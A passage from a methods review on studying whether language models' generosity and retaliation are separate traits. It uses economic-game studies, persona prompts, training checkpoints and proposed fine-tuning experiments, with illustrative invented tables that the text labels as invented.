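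Some models made offers that no such calculation could justify. In one reply, Mistral 7B advised a person playing against an AI to keep $1 and give away $9. A proposer could keep far more and still be likely to have the offer accepted. But the advice could reflect poor strategy rather than kindness, since Araujo and Uhlig also found replies that described the game as zero-sum or claimed that a very generous split was an equilibrium.

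Averages also hide large differences between settings. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44% on average, but with $10 at stake, it offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI and only about 20% when it advised a person. Using Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates to compare all six models in a single setting, with $10 at stake and an AI in both roles, lowers the rank correlation between offers and minimum shares from 0.77 to 0.37. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for most of the drop, because in that setting it made the largest offers and stated the second-lowest minimum, 2.4%. It looks less like a norm-follower than like a very generous player that hardly ever punishes.

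Both Llama models, DeepSeek and Mistral offered a smaller share of the sum as it grew, while Gemma offered a larger share and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. The models' ranking could therefore depend on whether a researcher used only $10 games or only $10,000 games.

### Punishment inside a group

Two other studies let models punish one another in repeated public goods games. They show how punishment affects a group, which is easy to confuse with how generosity and retaliation are related across models.

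Bin Tareaf tested groups of four players with and without a punishment option. Each player received 20 points per round for ten rounds. Every point in the common pool returned 0.4 points to each of the four, so players lost 0.6 points for each point they contributed. With the punishment option, players could then spend up to 10 points punishing each of the others, and each point spent took 3 points from the punished player.

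In human experiments, the option to pay to punish others usually raises contributions, but it significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data to test, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Across eleven models, contributions tended to fall further in those that spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84). Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never paid to punish, and their contributions did not change.

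The −0.84 correlation is between spending on punishment and the change in contributions, not their level, so it isn't evidence that punitive models are less generous. Without punishment, Qwen3-8B contributed everything and Qwen3-14B contributed half, but they have the same values in this correlation because neither spent anything on punishment or changed its contributions.

The level of contributions can even push the correlation the other way. Qwen3-32B was already contributing nothing by the final round, so its final contributions could not fall. Only a model that starts high has room for a large drop. If generous models also punished the most, they could show the same pattern Bin Tareaf found.

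The direction of cause is also uncertain. Punishment may have discouraged contributions, particularly if models punished the highest contributors, as some of Teo's did. Or contributions may have fallen for some other reason and provoked more punishment. Each model was both punisher and target, so its spending on punishment reflects both how its group behaved and how punitive it is.

To test whether generosity and retaliation are separate traits, a researcher would correlate spending on punishment with first-round contributions in the game without punishment. Bin Tareaf's public data should allow this, but the result would depend on very few models, because eight of the eleven contributed similar shares of their points in the first round, between 40% and 57%. The other three, which contributed 15%, 100% and 100%, all belong to the Qwen3 family.

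*Corrupted by Reasoning* used groups of seven and let players choose in each round whether to join a group with sanctions. Those who joined received 20 extra tokens they could use to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on a reward added 1 token to a member's payoff, and each spent on punishment removed 3. Punishment therefore had its own budget, as in the recommended battery.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
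|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

People in the experiment that inspired the game used 1.66 punishments for every reward, but all nine models used rewards more often than punishments. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people did, so its groups sustained cooperation with very little punishment.

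Contributions and the ratio of punishments to rewards have a rank correlation of −0.38 across the nine models. This doesn't establish that generous models punish less, because the ratio also depends on how often a model rewards others. A model that hands out 10 punishments and 100 rewards has a ratio of 0.1, while one that hands out one of each has a ratio of 1. Rewarding others is also a form of generosity, so a generous model may have a lower ratio because it gives more rewards, even if it punishes as often as other models.

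The groups also differed in how much free-riding there was to punish. In GPT-4o's groups, no model contributed a quarter or less of its tokens, and the models never punished each other. In o1-mini's groups, 69% of contributions were that low. We can't tell whether GPT-4o would have punished a free-rider, because its groups didn't have any.

In Li and Shirado's games, reasoning reduced second-party punishment in every pair of reasoning and non-reasoning models. In these results, by contrast, more reasoning went with higher contributions and more punishments per reward across the three settings of o3-mini, which differ only in how much the model reasons. This is weak evidence, because the high setting had only one run and the three versions interacted with copies of themselves. But it is another reason to doubt that reasoning simply weakens one underlying disposition.

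### Third-party punishment on its own

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) collected far more decisions about punishment than the other studies but included no giving game. Participants watched one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. They could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a price of 0 to 9 of their own 10 points. Each participant saw all 60 combinations of split and price.

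The study compared 1,017 people with four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with one human participant's profile in its prompt. A correlation across models would still have a sample size of four.

The models punished much more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, about 35 times for GPT-3.5 and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became less equal, whereas the models' punishment jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed high, as though they were following a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

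This suggests that the battery's thefts of 10, 20 and 40 points may all be large enough to trigger the same response. A 16–14 split gives one player about 53% of the total, and a 10-point theft in the battery leaves the thief with 55%. Adding a theft of 2 or 3 points would be an easy way to test whether some models tolerate small offences.

Price was more useful for telling the models apart. The two reasoning models responded to it more than the other two did, though less than people did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. If a researcher tested only one price, the order of the models could depend on which price it was. This is a reason to vary the price, but averaging over prices can combine opposite reactions. A score for GPT-3.5 would be hard to interpret because it isn't clear that the model treated the price as a cost.

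Liu and colleagues' emotion ratings also affected the results. In the main experiment, participants rated how they felt after seeing the split and again after deciding. When they removed these ratings in a second experiment, both people and models punished less. The drop was much larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same size in o3-mini as in people.

Adding such questions only to the punishment games would therefore raise some models' punishment scores more than others'. The models that reacted most would rank higher in every punishment game. This would make the punishment scores correlate more strongly with one another without changing giving, and the result could look very much like the human pattern.

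## Testing across personas within one model

Personas are much easier to obtain than models. A researcher can write 500 character descriptions and give each to the same model to get 500 units of analysis. Running the battery's 49 prompts once per persona requires only 24,500 short answers. Because all the personas share the same weights, differences in model size, training or release date cannot explain why one gives more than another.

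The disadvantage is that the researcher decides who is in the sample, and this decision can fix the correlation before any game begins.

### How the choice of personas sets the correlation

Suppose a model follows persona prompts perfectly. It gives 50 points as dictator when told to be generous and 10 when told to be selfish. It refuses offers below 40 as ultimatum responder when told to be vengeful and below 10 when told to be forgiving. Two researchers each write 100 personas for this model. One thinks of people as mostly kind or cruel, while the other writes 25 personas for each of the four combinations of the two traits.

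| Persona | Points given | Minimum acceptable offer | Number in the kind-or-cruel set | Number in the crossed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous and forgiving | 50 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Generous and vengeful | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Selfish and forgiving | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Selfish and vengeful | 10 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Correlation of giving with minimum offer | | | −0.6 | 0 |

In the kind-or-cruel set, 20% of personas score high on both measures or low on both, and 80% score high on one and low on the other. Half the personas score high on each measure, so the correlation is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The model behaves identically in both studies, so the difference between −0.6 and 0 comes entirely from the researchers' choice of personas.

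More personas would not help. With 1,000 in the same proportions, the first researcher would get a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to −0.56, but this precise estimate would only reflect which combinations of traits they tended to write. The second researcher's correlation of zero is no better as evidence of a dissociation, because it results from writing equal numbers of each combination.

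A persona study can still be useful if the researcher chooses the sample to suit the question. The table gives a design for each of three questions.

| Question | Personas to use | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model act out the split when told to? | Every combination of generosity and vengefulness | Whether each instruction changes only its own scores |
| Does a prompt about giving also change punishment? | Several levels of generosity, with no mention of punishment | The change in punishment between the lowest and highest levels |
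| Do human profiles reproduce the human pattern? | Profiles of real people, without their punishment scores | The correlations among all the scores |

### Acting out the split on request

For the first question, a researcher could cross five levels of generosity with five levels of vengefulness and write several versions of each of the 25 personas, since wording can matter as much here as in the games. The researcher could then measure how much the generosity instruction affects punishment and how much the vengefulness instruction affects giving, which is informative in a way that the correlation between giving and punishment across the grid is not. If both effects are close to zero, while each instruction strongly affects the behavior it targets, the model can vary the two traits separately. Personas that are both generous and vengeful are the hardest test, because a model that treats kindness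 as a single quality might play them as forgiving.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used a similar crossed design in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, though none of their games had a punishment option. They wrote 24 personas with different combinations of preferences and gave them to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played 500 versions of three two-player games: a public goods game, one in which players contribute to avert a possible loss, and one in which they harvest a shared resource. The other player followed a scripted rule, which was stated in the prompt.

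Abels and colleagues then worked backwards from the choices to the preferences that best explained them, while allowing for mistakes and short-sighted planning. They assumed that a player values an outcome according to

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the player's own points, Y is the other player's points and E is the effect on the environment. The weight on points is m, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the other player's points. The weights q and e measure dislike of inequality and concern for the environment. (A negative q means that the player likes inequality.) The sizes of m, q and e add up to 1.

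The models mostly did as instructed. The correlation between intended and estimated preferences was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. The average estimated a was 0.05 for personas meant to care only about their own points and 0.93 for those meant to care only about the other player's. Intermediate personas were harder to tell apart. When the intended m was 1/3 or 1/2, the average estimates were 0.47 and 0.48. The middle levels of a five-by-five grid could therefore be nearly identical.

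Preferences estimated in one game correlated with those estimated in another about as strongly as the prompted preferences did, and sometimes more strongly. Abels and colleagues also used all their estimates from one game to predict the model's choices in another. In most cases, these predictions were correct at least as often as predictions that assumed the model followed its prompted preferences perfectly. But the estimates did not always match across games. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average estimated e of 0.985 in the loss game and 0.42 in the harvesting game.

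Without a persona, all three models weighted the other player's points about as heavily as their own in one-shot choices between fixed allocations, but gave them almost no weight in the three games. Dictator giving and public-goods contributions may therefore correlate less than a researcher would expect, even though both count as generosity.

Under the formula, giving and punishment could also look separate even if the persona has no taste for retaliation. Suppose a thief takes 20 points, leaving the persona with 80 and the thief with 120, and the persona can pay 10 to remove 50. Punishing would leave both with 70, so it would change U by −m[10(1 − a) + 50a] + 40q. The next table applies this to four of the preference profiles and also lists what each would give as dictator with 100 points.

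| Persona | m | a | q | Points given | Change in U from punishing | Punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | No |
| Altruistic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | −50 | No |
| Selfish, dislikes inequality | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | +15 | Yes |
| Altruistic, dislikes inequality | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | −5 | No |

The correlation between giving and punishing is exactly zero across all four personas, +1 across only the two selfish ones, and −1 across only the second and third. Yet none of the four wants revenge, and they differ only in altruism and dislike of inequality.

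A researcher could test this explanation by estimating each persona's preferences from its giving and using them to predict its punishment. Giving up 10 points to remove 10 from the other player is an especially useful case because it lowers both players' scores without narrowing the gap, so it can never increase U. A persona that does this must have some other motive or have misunderstood the game.

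### Changing giving without mentioning punishment

In the second design, the researcher changes one disposition and measures whether the other changes too, as in the puppy experiment by Chierchia and colleagues. If a more generous persona punishes less, that suggests a single trait of niceness rather than separate traits. The human experiment was too small to tell, but a researcher can run a persona prompt thousands of times.

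Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) use a convenient prompt format in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*. They describe the model as a player with, for example, an altruism of 2 out of 5, then ask it for a decision. They used ten game roles, including dictator, public-goods contributor, second player in the trust game and ultimatum responder. Raising the stated altruism level increased giving in GPT-4.1 and four other models. To find out whether it also changes retaliation, a researcher would add the battery's other punishment games and compare the scores at each altruism level.

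The comparison needs a placebo, because changing any number in a prompt may change the answer. Jackson and colleagues used irrelevant traits, such as fondness for the smell of old books. Even these varied the answers enough to match individual people's choices better than a prompt with no traits did. A 6-point drop in the minimum acceptable offer between the lowest and highest levels of altruism would mean little if changing the level of fondness for the smell of old books could move it by 5.

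The choice of trait matters too. Jackson and colleagues found that fairness was the single trait that best reproduced the range of human choices, both for dictators and for ultimatum responders. But a fairness prompt would be a poor test of whether giving affects punishment, because "fair" could reasonably describe both giving and punishing.

Telling a model to be agreeable has a similar problem, because an agreeable person is by definition less likely to start a conflict. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) gave seven models nine levels of agreeableness or openness to experience and had them respond to offers in a $10 ultimatum game, with 50 runs of each combination. More agreeable personas accepted more offers, as the niceness account predicts, but the models may only have been following the instruction. The study also had no giving game.

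In every model except GPT-4, acceptance sometimes reversed direction as the wording for agreeableness or openness became stronger. A test with only two levels of wording strength could miss these reversals or even get the direction of the effect wrong.

It would be better to use several descriptions of giving, each as narrow as possible, such as a habit of sharing windfalls with strangers. The researcher should also run the test in reverse, using prompts that describe taking revenge and measuring how much the model gives, because the two effects may differ. For example, a model might play generous characters as forgiving but play vengeful characters as no less generous than anyone else.

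### Using the profiles of real people

The third design takes the mix of personas from a human sample, so the researcher no longer decides how often generosity and vengefulness go together. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) built 1,000 agents from Econographics, a dataset of 21 behavioural measures for each of 1,000 Americans. In the human data, generosity and punishment again fell on separate components. One included altruism, trust and reciprocity, and the other included patience and the punishment of both cheats and cooperators.

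Each agent received one person's traits and then played the ultimatum game. Without traits, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins out of 100. With traits, the models rejected more unfair offers, as people do. For GPT-4o, giving agents all 21 traits cut the distance between their responses and human ones from 0.289 to 0.090 (zero is a perfect match). Gemini's responses were closer to human ones when agents received six traits (0.082) than when they received all 21 (0.172).

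These figures describe the whole group, so a thousand agents could match the human acceptance rates even if the wrong agents rejected offers. Kitadai and colleagues could not check this because their human ultimatum data came from different people. They also did not test whether an agent's generosity predicted its rejections.

The same agents could be used for that test if the researcher removed the punishment scores from their profiles and kept the altruism and trust scores. If a profile states both how altruistic a person is and how much they punish, a model that follows it will copy the human correlation. Without the punishment scores, the model has to infer how a generous person would respond to being cheated. If it associates generosity with forgiveness, the agents' giving and punishment will correlate negatively. The researcher can then check the agents' punishment against the omitted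 scores, which show how much the same 1,000 people punished.

A more cautious version also removes the giving scores. The remaining traits, such as overconfidence and attitudes to risk, may predict so little about either behaviour that all the agents act alike. The correlation between giving and punishment would then be close to zero because the agents barely varied, which would not show that the two traits are separate.

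Even a representative sample of people may not produce representative behaviour. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the records of 3,691 participants in public goods experiments into profiles and used them to simulate new experiments. They scored the simulations on a scale where 0 meant no better than a simple uninformed guess and 100 meant as close to the human results as another human sample.

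| Information in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| How sharply the person cut contributions after others behaved badly | 65.5 |
| Every feature found in the person's record | 62.5 |
| Summaries of survey answers | 18.6 |
| No profile | −1.0 |
| General-purpose personas from the Nemotron library | −1.5 |
| Backstories based on age, politics and similar facts | −8.7 |

One well-chosen fact about a person's behaviour improved the simulation far more than a general description of the person. But profiles can also make a simulation worse. When Na and colleagues took the best single feature from a different game, in which players request sums of money, and applied it to the public goods game, the score fell to −68.0. These scores are based on a group's total earnings, so they do not show whether the simulated people had realistic combinations of traits.

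*Beyond Persona Prompting* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) tested combinations of traits directly, using personality questionnaires instead of games. The researchers started with real people's scores on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They gave some synthetic respondents these scores in a persona prompt. For others, they trained a small add-on to the model on 15,775 people's answers to 30 questionnaire items. The synthetic respondents then answered 20 other items, and the researchers compared the factors in their answers with those in human answers.

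They compared factors using Tucker's congruence, which is 1 when two factors have the same pattern of loadings. Researchers usually consider two factors fairly similar when their congruence is at least 0.85. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Respondents | Congruence with the human factors |
|---|---|
| Model with no trait information | 0.28 |
| Persona prompt, traits described in words | 0.46 |
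| Persona prompt, traits given as numbers | 0.50 |
| Trained add-on | 0.84–0.86 |
| One half of the human sample compared with the other | 0.99 |

Persona prompts recovered the human factors poorly in a very small model. This is a reason for caution in any study that relies on such prompts, although larger models may follow a profile better.

The trained respondents did much better, but they had trouble reproducing the correlations between factors. These matter most here because whether generosity and retaliation are separate depends on the correlation between two factors. Milano and Marocco had drawn the synthetic people's traits from a distribution with the human correlations built in. The answers preserved the signs of these correlations but reproduced their sizes less accurately. The error was 0.64 for this model and 0.73 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.20 between two halves of the human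 sample.

Milano and Marocco also found that a crude stereotype, that all desirable traits go together, matched human results nearly as well as the trained respondents did. They gave the respondents questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, and compared how the scores correlated with personality to published human results. The match averaged 0.87 for the trained respondents and 0.82 for the stereotype, which was applied without a model. Generosity and retaliation make a better test than most pairs of traits, because the stereotype predicts a negative correlation and the human correlation is usually close to zero.

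They sampled each answer from the model's probabilities, because always taking the most likely answer removes the variation specific to each item, which factor analysis needs. The same applies to games. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which is reasonable for comparing acceptance rates, but in a factor analysis it could make the agents look more consistent than people are.

### The model's own dispositions or its picture of people

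If a careful study finds that generous personas punish less, the result might show how the model itself tends to behave, or only what it has learned about characters who give and characters who take revenge.

There is good evidence that models have a picture of which traits go together. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cruel–kind to calculate how closely each pair of traits went together in people's impressions. They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act out both ends of 385 scales and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. The difference between the activations at the two ends of a scale gave a direction for that trait. The relations between these directions correlated with the relations between the human ratings at 0.77, or 0.71 without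 near-synonyms.

Two dimensions, intellectual competence and warmth, accounted for 59% of the variation among the model's trait directions. The cruel–kind and forgiving–vengeful scales were both among those most strongly tied to warmth. In effect, the model has learned the kind-or-cruel set from the first example. This roughly matches how people imagine characters, but not how they behave in experiments.

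Zakazov and colleagues found a clearer conflict between the picture and human behaviour. They ran a text version of the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders a participant to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. Agreeable people tend to go further, perhaps because refusing is disagreeable. GPT-4o's most agreeable characters stopped at level 5.5 on average and its least agreeable ones at level 33.9. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the character was. (Shocking someone under orders isn't costly punishment, but the same habit could easily affect a punishment game.)

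The argument for the other reading is that the model's usual Assistant character may be related to the other roles it can play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as they played 275 roles. In all three models, the main dimension of variation between roles ran from those such as bard and ghost to those such as evaluator and consultant, and the default Assistant lay close to the evaluator and consultant end. "Generous" was among the five traits most similar to the Assistant in Qwen and Llama, and "petty" was among the five least similar in Gemma and Llama.

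Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the Assistant character in some conversations, particularly when users are emotionally vulnerable or ask the model to reflect on its own workings. If this drift makes a model both less generous and pettier, a correlation found across personas could predict how its ordinary behaviour changes. Lu and colleagues did not test this with games.

Their results don't exclude the first reading, though. The main dimensions were nearly identical in the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, so they probably came from human writing. Both readings may be partly right, since the model's own character may be built from what it learned about other people's.

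The Assistant can also distort a persona study because a model may play a role only halfway, keeping some of the Assistant's habits. If the Assistant is generous and forgiving, half-played villains will give more and punish less than fully played ones, which makes the correlation between generosity and retaliation more negative. Lu and colleagues used a second model to label each answer as fully, somewhat or not in character. A researcher could use such labels to check whether the correlation holds among the fully played personas alone.

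Geng and colleagues had trouble getting the model to act out negative traits at all when the prompt named only the trait. They solved this by adding a character known for it, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". On the 220 traits they could compare, adding characters raised the match with human impressions from 0.64 to 0.78. This method is a problem for a test of generosity and retaliation, because a famous character also brings in all their other traits.

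Two further comparisons would help to separate a model's dispositions from its beliefs about people. The simpler is to ask the model to predict what each described person would do, as well as to play that person. If the predictions and the role-played answers show the same correlations, the persona study has probably measured the model's beliefs about people. The two sets of answers may well differ, as GPT-5.4's did when Saponara and colleagues asked it to divide points.

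In the other comparison, the researcher gives the same personas to several models, averages each persona's scores across the models, and subtracts that average from each model's own score. The average reflects how the models tend to play the persona, so the difference shows whether a given model plays it as more generous or more punitive than the others do. If the characters that one model plays more generously than the others do are also more forgiving than in the other models, that link is specific to the model.

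Jackson and colleagues found that the effects of five traits on ten game roles in GPT-4.1 correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those in each of the other four models. Most of a persona prompt's effect therefore seems to be common to models from different developers, and a researcher would need many runs of each persona to measure the part specific to one model reliably.

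## Testing across checkpoints and fine-tunes

Persona prompts show only how a model plays the characters a researcher describes, because they don't change its weights. Training changes the weights, and therefore how the model behaves without a persona. A researcher can follow one model through the stages of its training, compare a developer's successive releases, or fine-tune copies of one model on a single trait and then measure the other. Fine-tuning takes the most work but gives the strongest evidence, because the researcher decides what changes. In a developer's training, generosity and retaliation may both shift for unrelated reasons.

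### Following one model through training

Consecutive checkpoints share most of their training history, so any two scores that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The table shows a hypothetical model at five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Giving | Punishing | Change in giving | Change in punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | +10 | +10 |
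| 3 | 24 | 30 | +4 | +10 |
| 4 | 34 | 34 | +10 | +4 |
| 5 | 38 | 38 | +4 | +4 |

The levels of giving and punishing correlate at 0.97 across checkpoints, but an unrelated ability that improved over the same period, such as spelling, would also correlate strongly with giving. The changes between checkpoints correlate at zero, so knowing how much giving rose does not help predict how much punishing rose. Researchers should therefore correlate changes rather than levels when testing whether the two traits are separate.

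But changes, like other difference scores, are noisier than levels. Suppose the true levels have a variance of 100, the true changes a variance of 10, and the error in each score a variance of 10. The reliability of the levels is 100 / 110, or 0.91, but that of the changes is only 10 / 30, or 0.33, because each change contains the error from two scores. Neighbouring changes also share a checkpoint, so a score that is too high by chance at checkpoint 3 makes the change from checkpoint 2 look too large and the change to checkpoint 4 look too small. It is better to measure one change per model, over a long stage of training, in many separate models.

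*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared cooperation across three versions of each of seven open models: the base model, the version trained on example answers, and the final version, trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In one game, each player could pay to benefit two others. When players could see up to forty past rounds, the base models paid in about 54% of decisions, the versions trained on examples in 14%, and the final versions in 10%.

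Training may not have made the models less generous, because some of the base models may not have been responding to the payoffs at all. The base models' average rate of paying hardly changed when the researchers varied how much the others gained, and a model that chose between the two options at random would pay 50% of the time.

Changes in how well a model understands the game could produce a false trade-off between generosity and retaliation. A model that answers at random gives about half its points. It also punishes innocent players as often as thieves, so its punishment score is zero. If it then learns to understand the game, its giving may fall below half while its punishment score rises above zero. Researchers therefore have to check comprehension at every stage before comparing the traits.

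None of the seven games in that study let players pay to punish. A search found no studies that score both giving and costly punishment at several training stages. However, all 21 models are public, so a researcher could run the battery on them.

A researcher can also train several branches from one starting point. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pre-training of Llama-3-8B on eleven different mixes of text, including legal, biomedical and literary writing. Each branch was trained separately from the original model. Subtracting Llama's original scores from those of all eleven branches would not change the correlation between generosity and retaliation, so the researcher can correlate the raw scores.

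The branches in the study had measurably different personality profiles, and some differences correlated with the style of the training text. For example, branches trained on text with more commands scored higher on extraversion. But the profiles came from a questionnaire, and models' questionnaire answers have predicted their behaviour poorly. It would be more useful to have the eleven models play the games.

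### Comparing successive releases

Successive releases are easier to test than checkpoints, because developers publish them anyway. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell across OpenAI's releases and rose across Google's. The table groups the models by size, since the full OpenAI series includes several sizes.

| Series | Releases, oldest first | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
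| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 | 53.7%, 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Among the Mini models, the fall is eightfold. The larger models, which faced only fixed strategies, barely changed. OpenAI's decline is therefore mainly among its small models, while Google's rise appears within a single product line.

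Generosity fell across OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. If one disposition raises both generosity and retaliation, retaliation should have followed the same trends. If the underlying trait is niceness, which raises generosity and lowers retaliation, retaliation should have risen across OpenAI's models and fallen across Google's. If retaliation moved in the same direction at both companies, it probably follows something else, such as general ability. Researchers could test these predictions with Affonso's data, which include ultimatum rejections and third-party punishment.

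Even a clear result would rest on little data, because the four series contain only six changes between releases. Developers also change the data, the training methods and the amount of reasoning at the same time, so a researcher could learn that retaliation and cooperation changed together, but not that one caused the other to change.

### Fine-tuning copies of one model

Fine-tuning can show whether changing a model's generosity also changes its retaliation. The fine-tuned copies start from identical weights and differ only in their training data, so any difference between them larger than the noise between training runs must come from the data.

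The closest template is *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which studied other behaviours. The researchers trained models on 1,000 invented documents, mixed with ordinary web text, about a character with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. The documents alone barely changed the models' behaviour. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first habit, and the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. Without the documents, the same training never produced the second habit.

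Hahm and colleagues also checked that the effect was specific to the habit the documents mentioned. When they trained a model on a similar habit that the documents didn't mention, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of responses.

Finally, they trained models on the second habit and tested for the first. For two of the three characters, the first habit appeared in at least 97% of responses. But training a model to discourage friendships produced no rubber-duck explanations. This may be because the training answers about friendship were in ordinary prose, which could have taught the model not to talk like a duck. Whatever the reason, a link between two behaviours can run in only one direction, and researchers who train only one of the behaviours would miss that.

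To apply this to games, a researcher needs four training sets of equal size.

| Training set | Giving examples | Punishing examples | Neutral examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Giving only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Punishing only | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The neutral examples have the same format but involve no other player. For instance, they could ask the model to divide points between two of its own accounts. Without them, a researcher could not distinguish the effect of learning to give from the effect of learning to answer with a number.

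The training answers should contain only the choice. If they also explained that sharing equally is fair, the model might learn a general rule about fairness and apply it to punishment. The punishing examples should include innocent players whom the model leaves alone, or the model may learn to take points from everyone.

The games used for measurement must differ from those used for training. A researcher could train giving on the dictator game and charitable donations, then measure it with public-goods contributions and trust-game returns. They could train punishment on cases of theft, then measure it with ultimatum-game rejections and punishment of free-riders. If training raises giving only in the dictator game, the model has learned how to respond to that game, but its generosity hasn't clearly changed. Finding no change in punishment would then be very weak evidence that the two traits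 are separate.

Many models already give away nearly half their points, which leaves little room for an increase. It would be sensible to train some copies to give less as well.

Each training set also needs several fine-tuning runs, perhaps five, with different random seeds, which determine the order of the examples and other random choices in training. The unit of analysis is the run, because playing 1,000 more games with one fine-tuned copy measures that copy more precisely but cannot show whether a second run on the same data would turn out differently.

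### The table of effects

Suppose the researcher trains five copies on each set and gets these average scores, out of 100, on the held-out games.

| Training set | Giving | Punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 | 30 |
| Giving only | 60 | 31 |
| Punishing only | 28 | 55 |
| Both | 48 | 56 |

Examples of giving raise giving from 40 to 60 when there are no examples of punishing, and from 28 to 48 when there are. Both increases are 20, so the average effect is +20. Repeating this calculation for the other combinations of example type and behavior gives a two-by-two table.

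| | Effect on giving | Effect on punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Giving examples | +20 | +1 |
| Punishing examples | −12 | +25 |

Training the model to punish also makes it give less, and the drop in giving is 48% as large as the rise in punishment. Training it to give leaves punishment almost unchanged, with a change only 5% as large as the rise in giving. If the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 4, the margin of error on each effect is also about 4.

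A correlation could not reveal this, because it is the same in both directions. If models differed mainly in how much of this punishment training they had received, giving and punishing would correlate negatively, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that generosity makes models forgiving.

The one-way result could mean that retaliation suppresses generosity, or that practice at harming other players makes the model hostile in general. Training another set of copies to take points from randomly chosen players could help distinguish these explanations. If those copies also give less, the cause is probably practice at harming other players rather than retaliation.

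The next table compares this result with three other possibilities, again with invented numbers.

| Explanation | Giving examples: giving | Giving examples: punishing | Punishing examples: giving | Punishing examples: punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate traits | +20 | 0 | 0 | +25 |
| Niceness | +20 | −10 | −12 | +25 |
| One norm-following or payoff-maximising factor | +20 | +11 | +9 | +25 |
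| One-way effect | +20 | +1 | −12 | +25 |

Fine-tuning can distinguish independent traits from a mixture of niceness and payoff-maximising, even though both would produce the same correlations. It still can't distinguish norm-following from payoff-maximising, because both predict the same results.

Whether generosity and retaliation are separate traits may depend on the starting model. In another experiment by Hahm and colleagues, some documents paired habit A with habit B and others paired B with C. Training on A then made the model show C in 64% to 100% of responses, though no document described A and C together. Similarly, training a model to be generous might also make it more forgiving if its pre-training text associates both traits with religious devotion. A model with different pre-training could lack that link, so the experiment needs repeating on models from several developers.

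### Preferences that researchers have trained into models

There is good evidence that fine-tuning can set an economic preference at a chosen level. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, then summarised each model's choices as a single number for risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, to varying degrees. The researchers then fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

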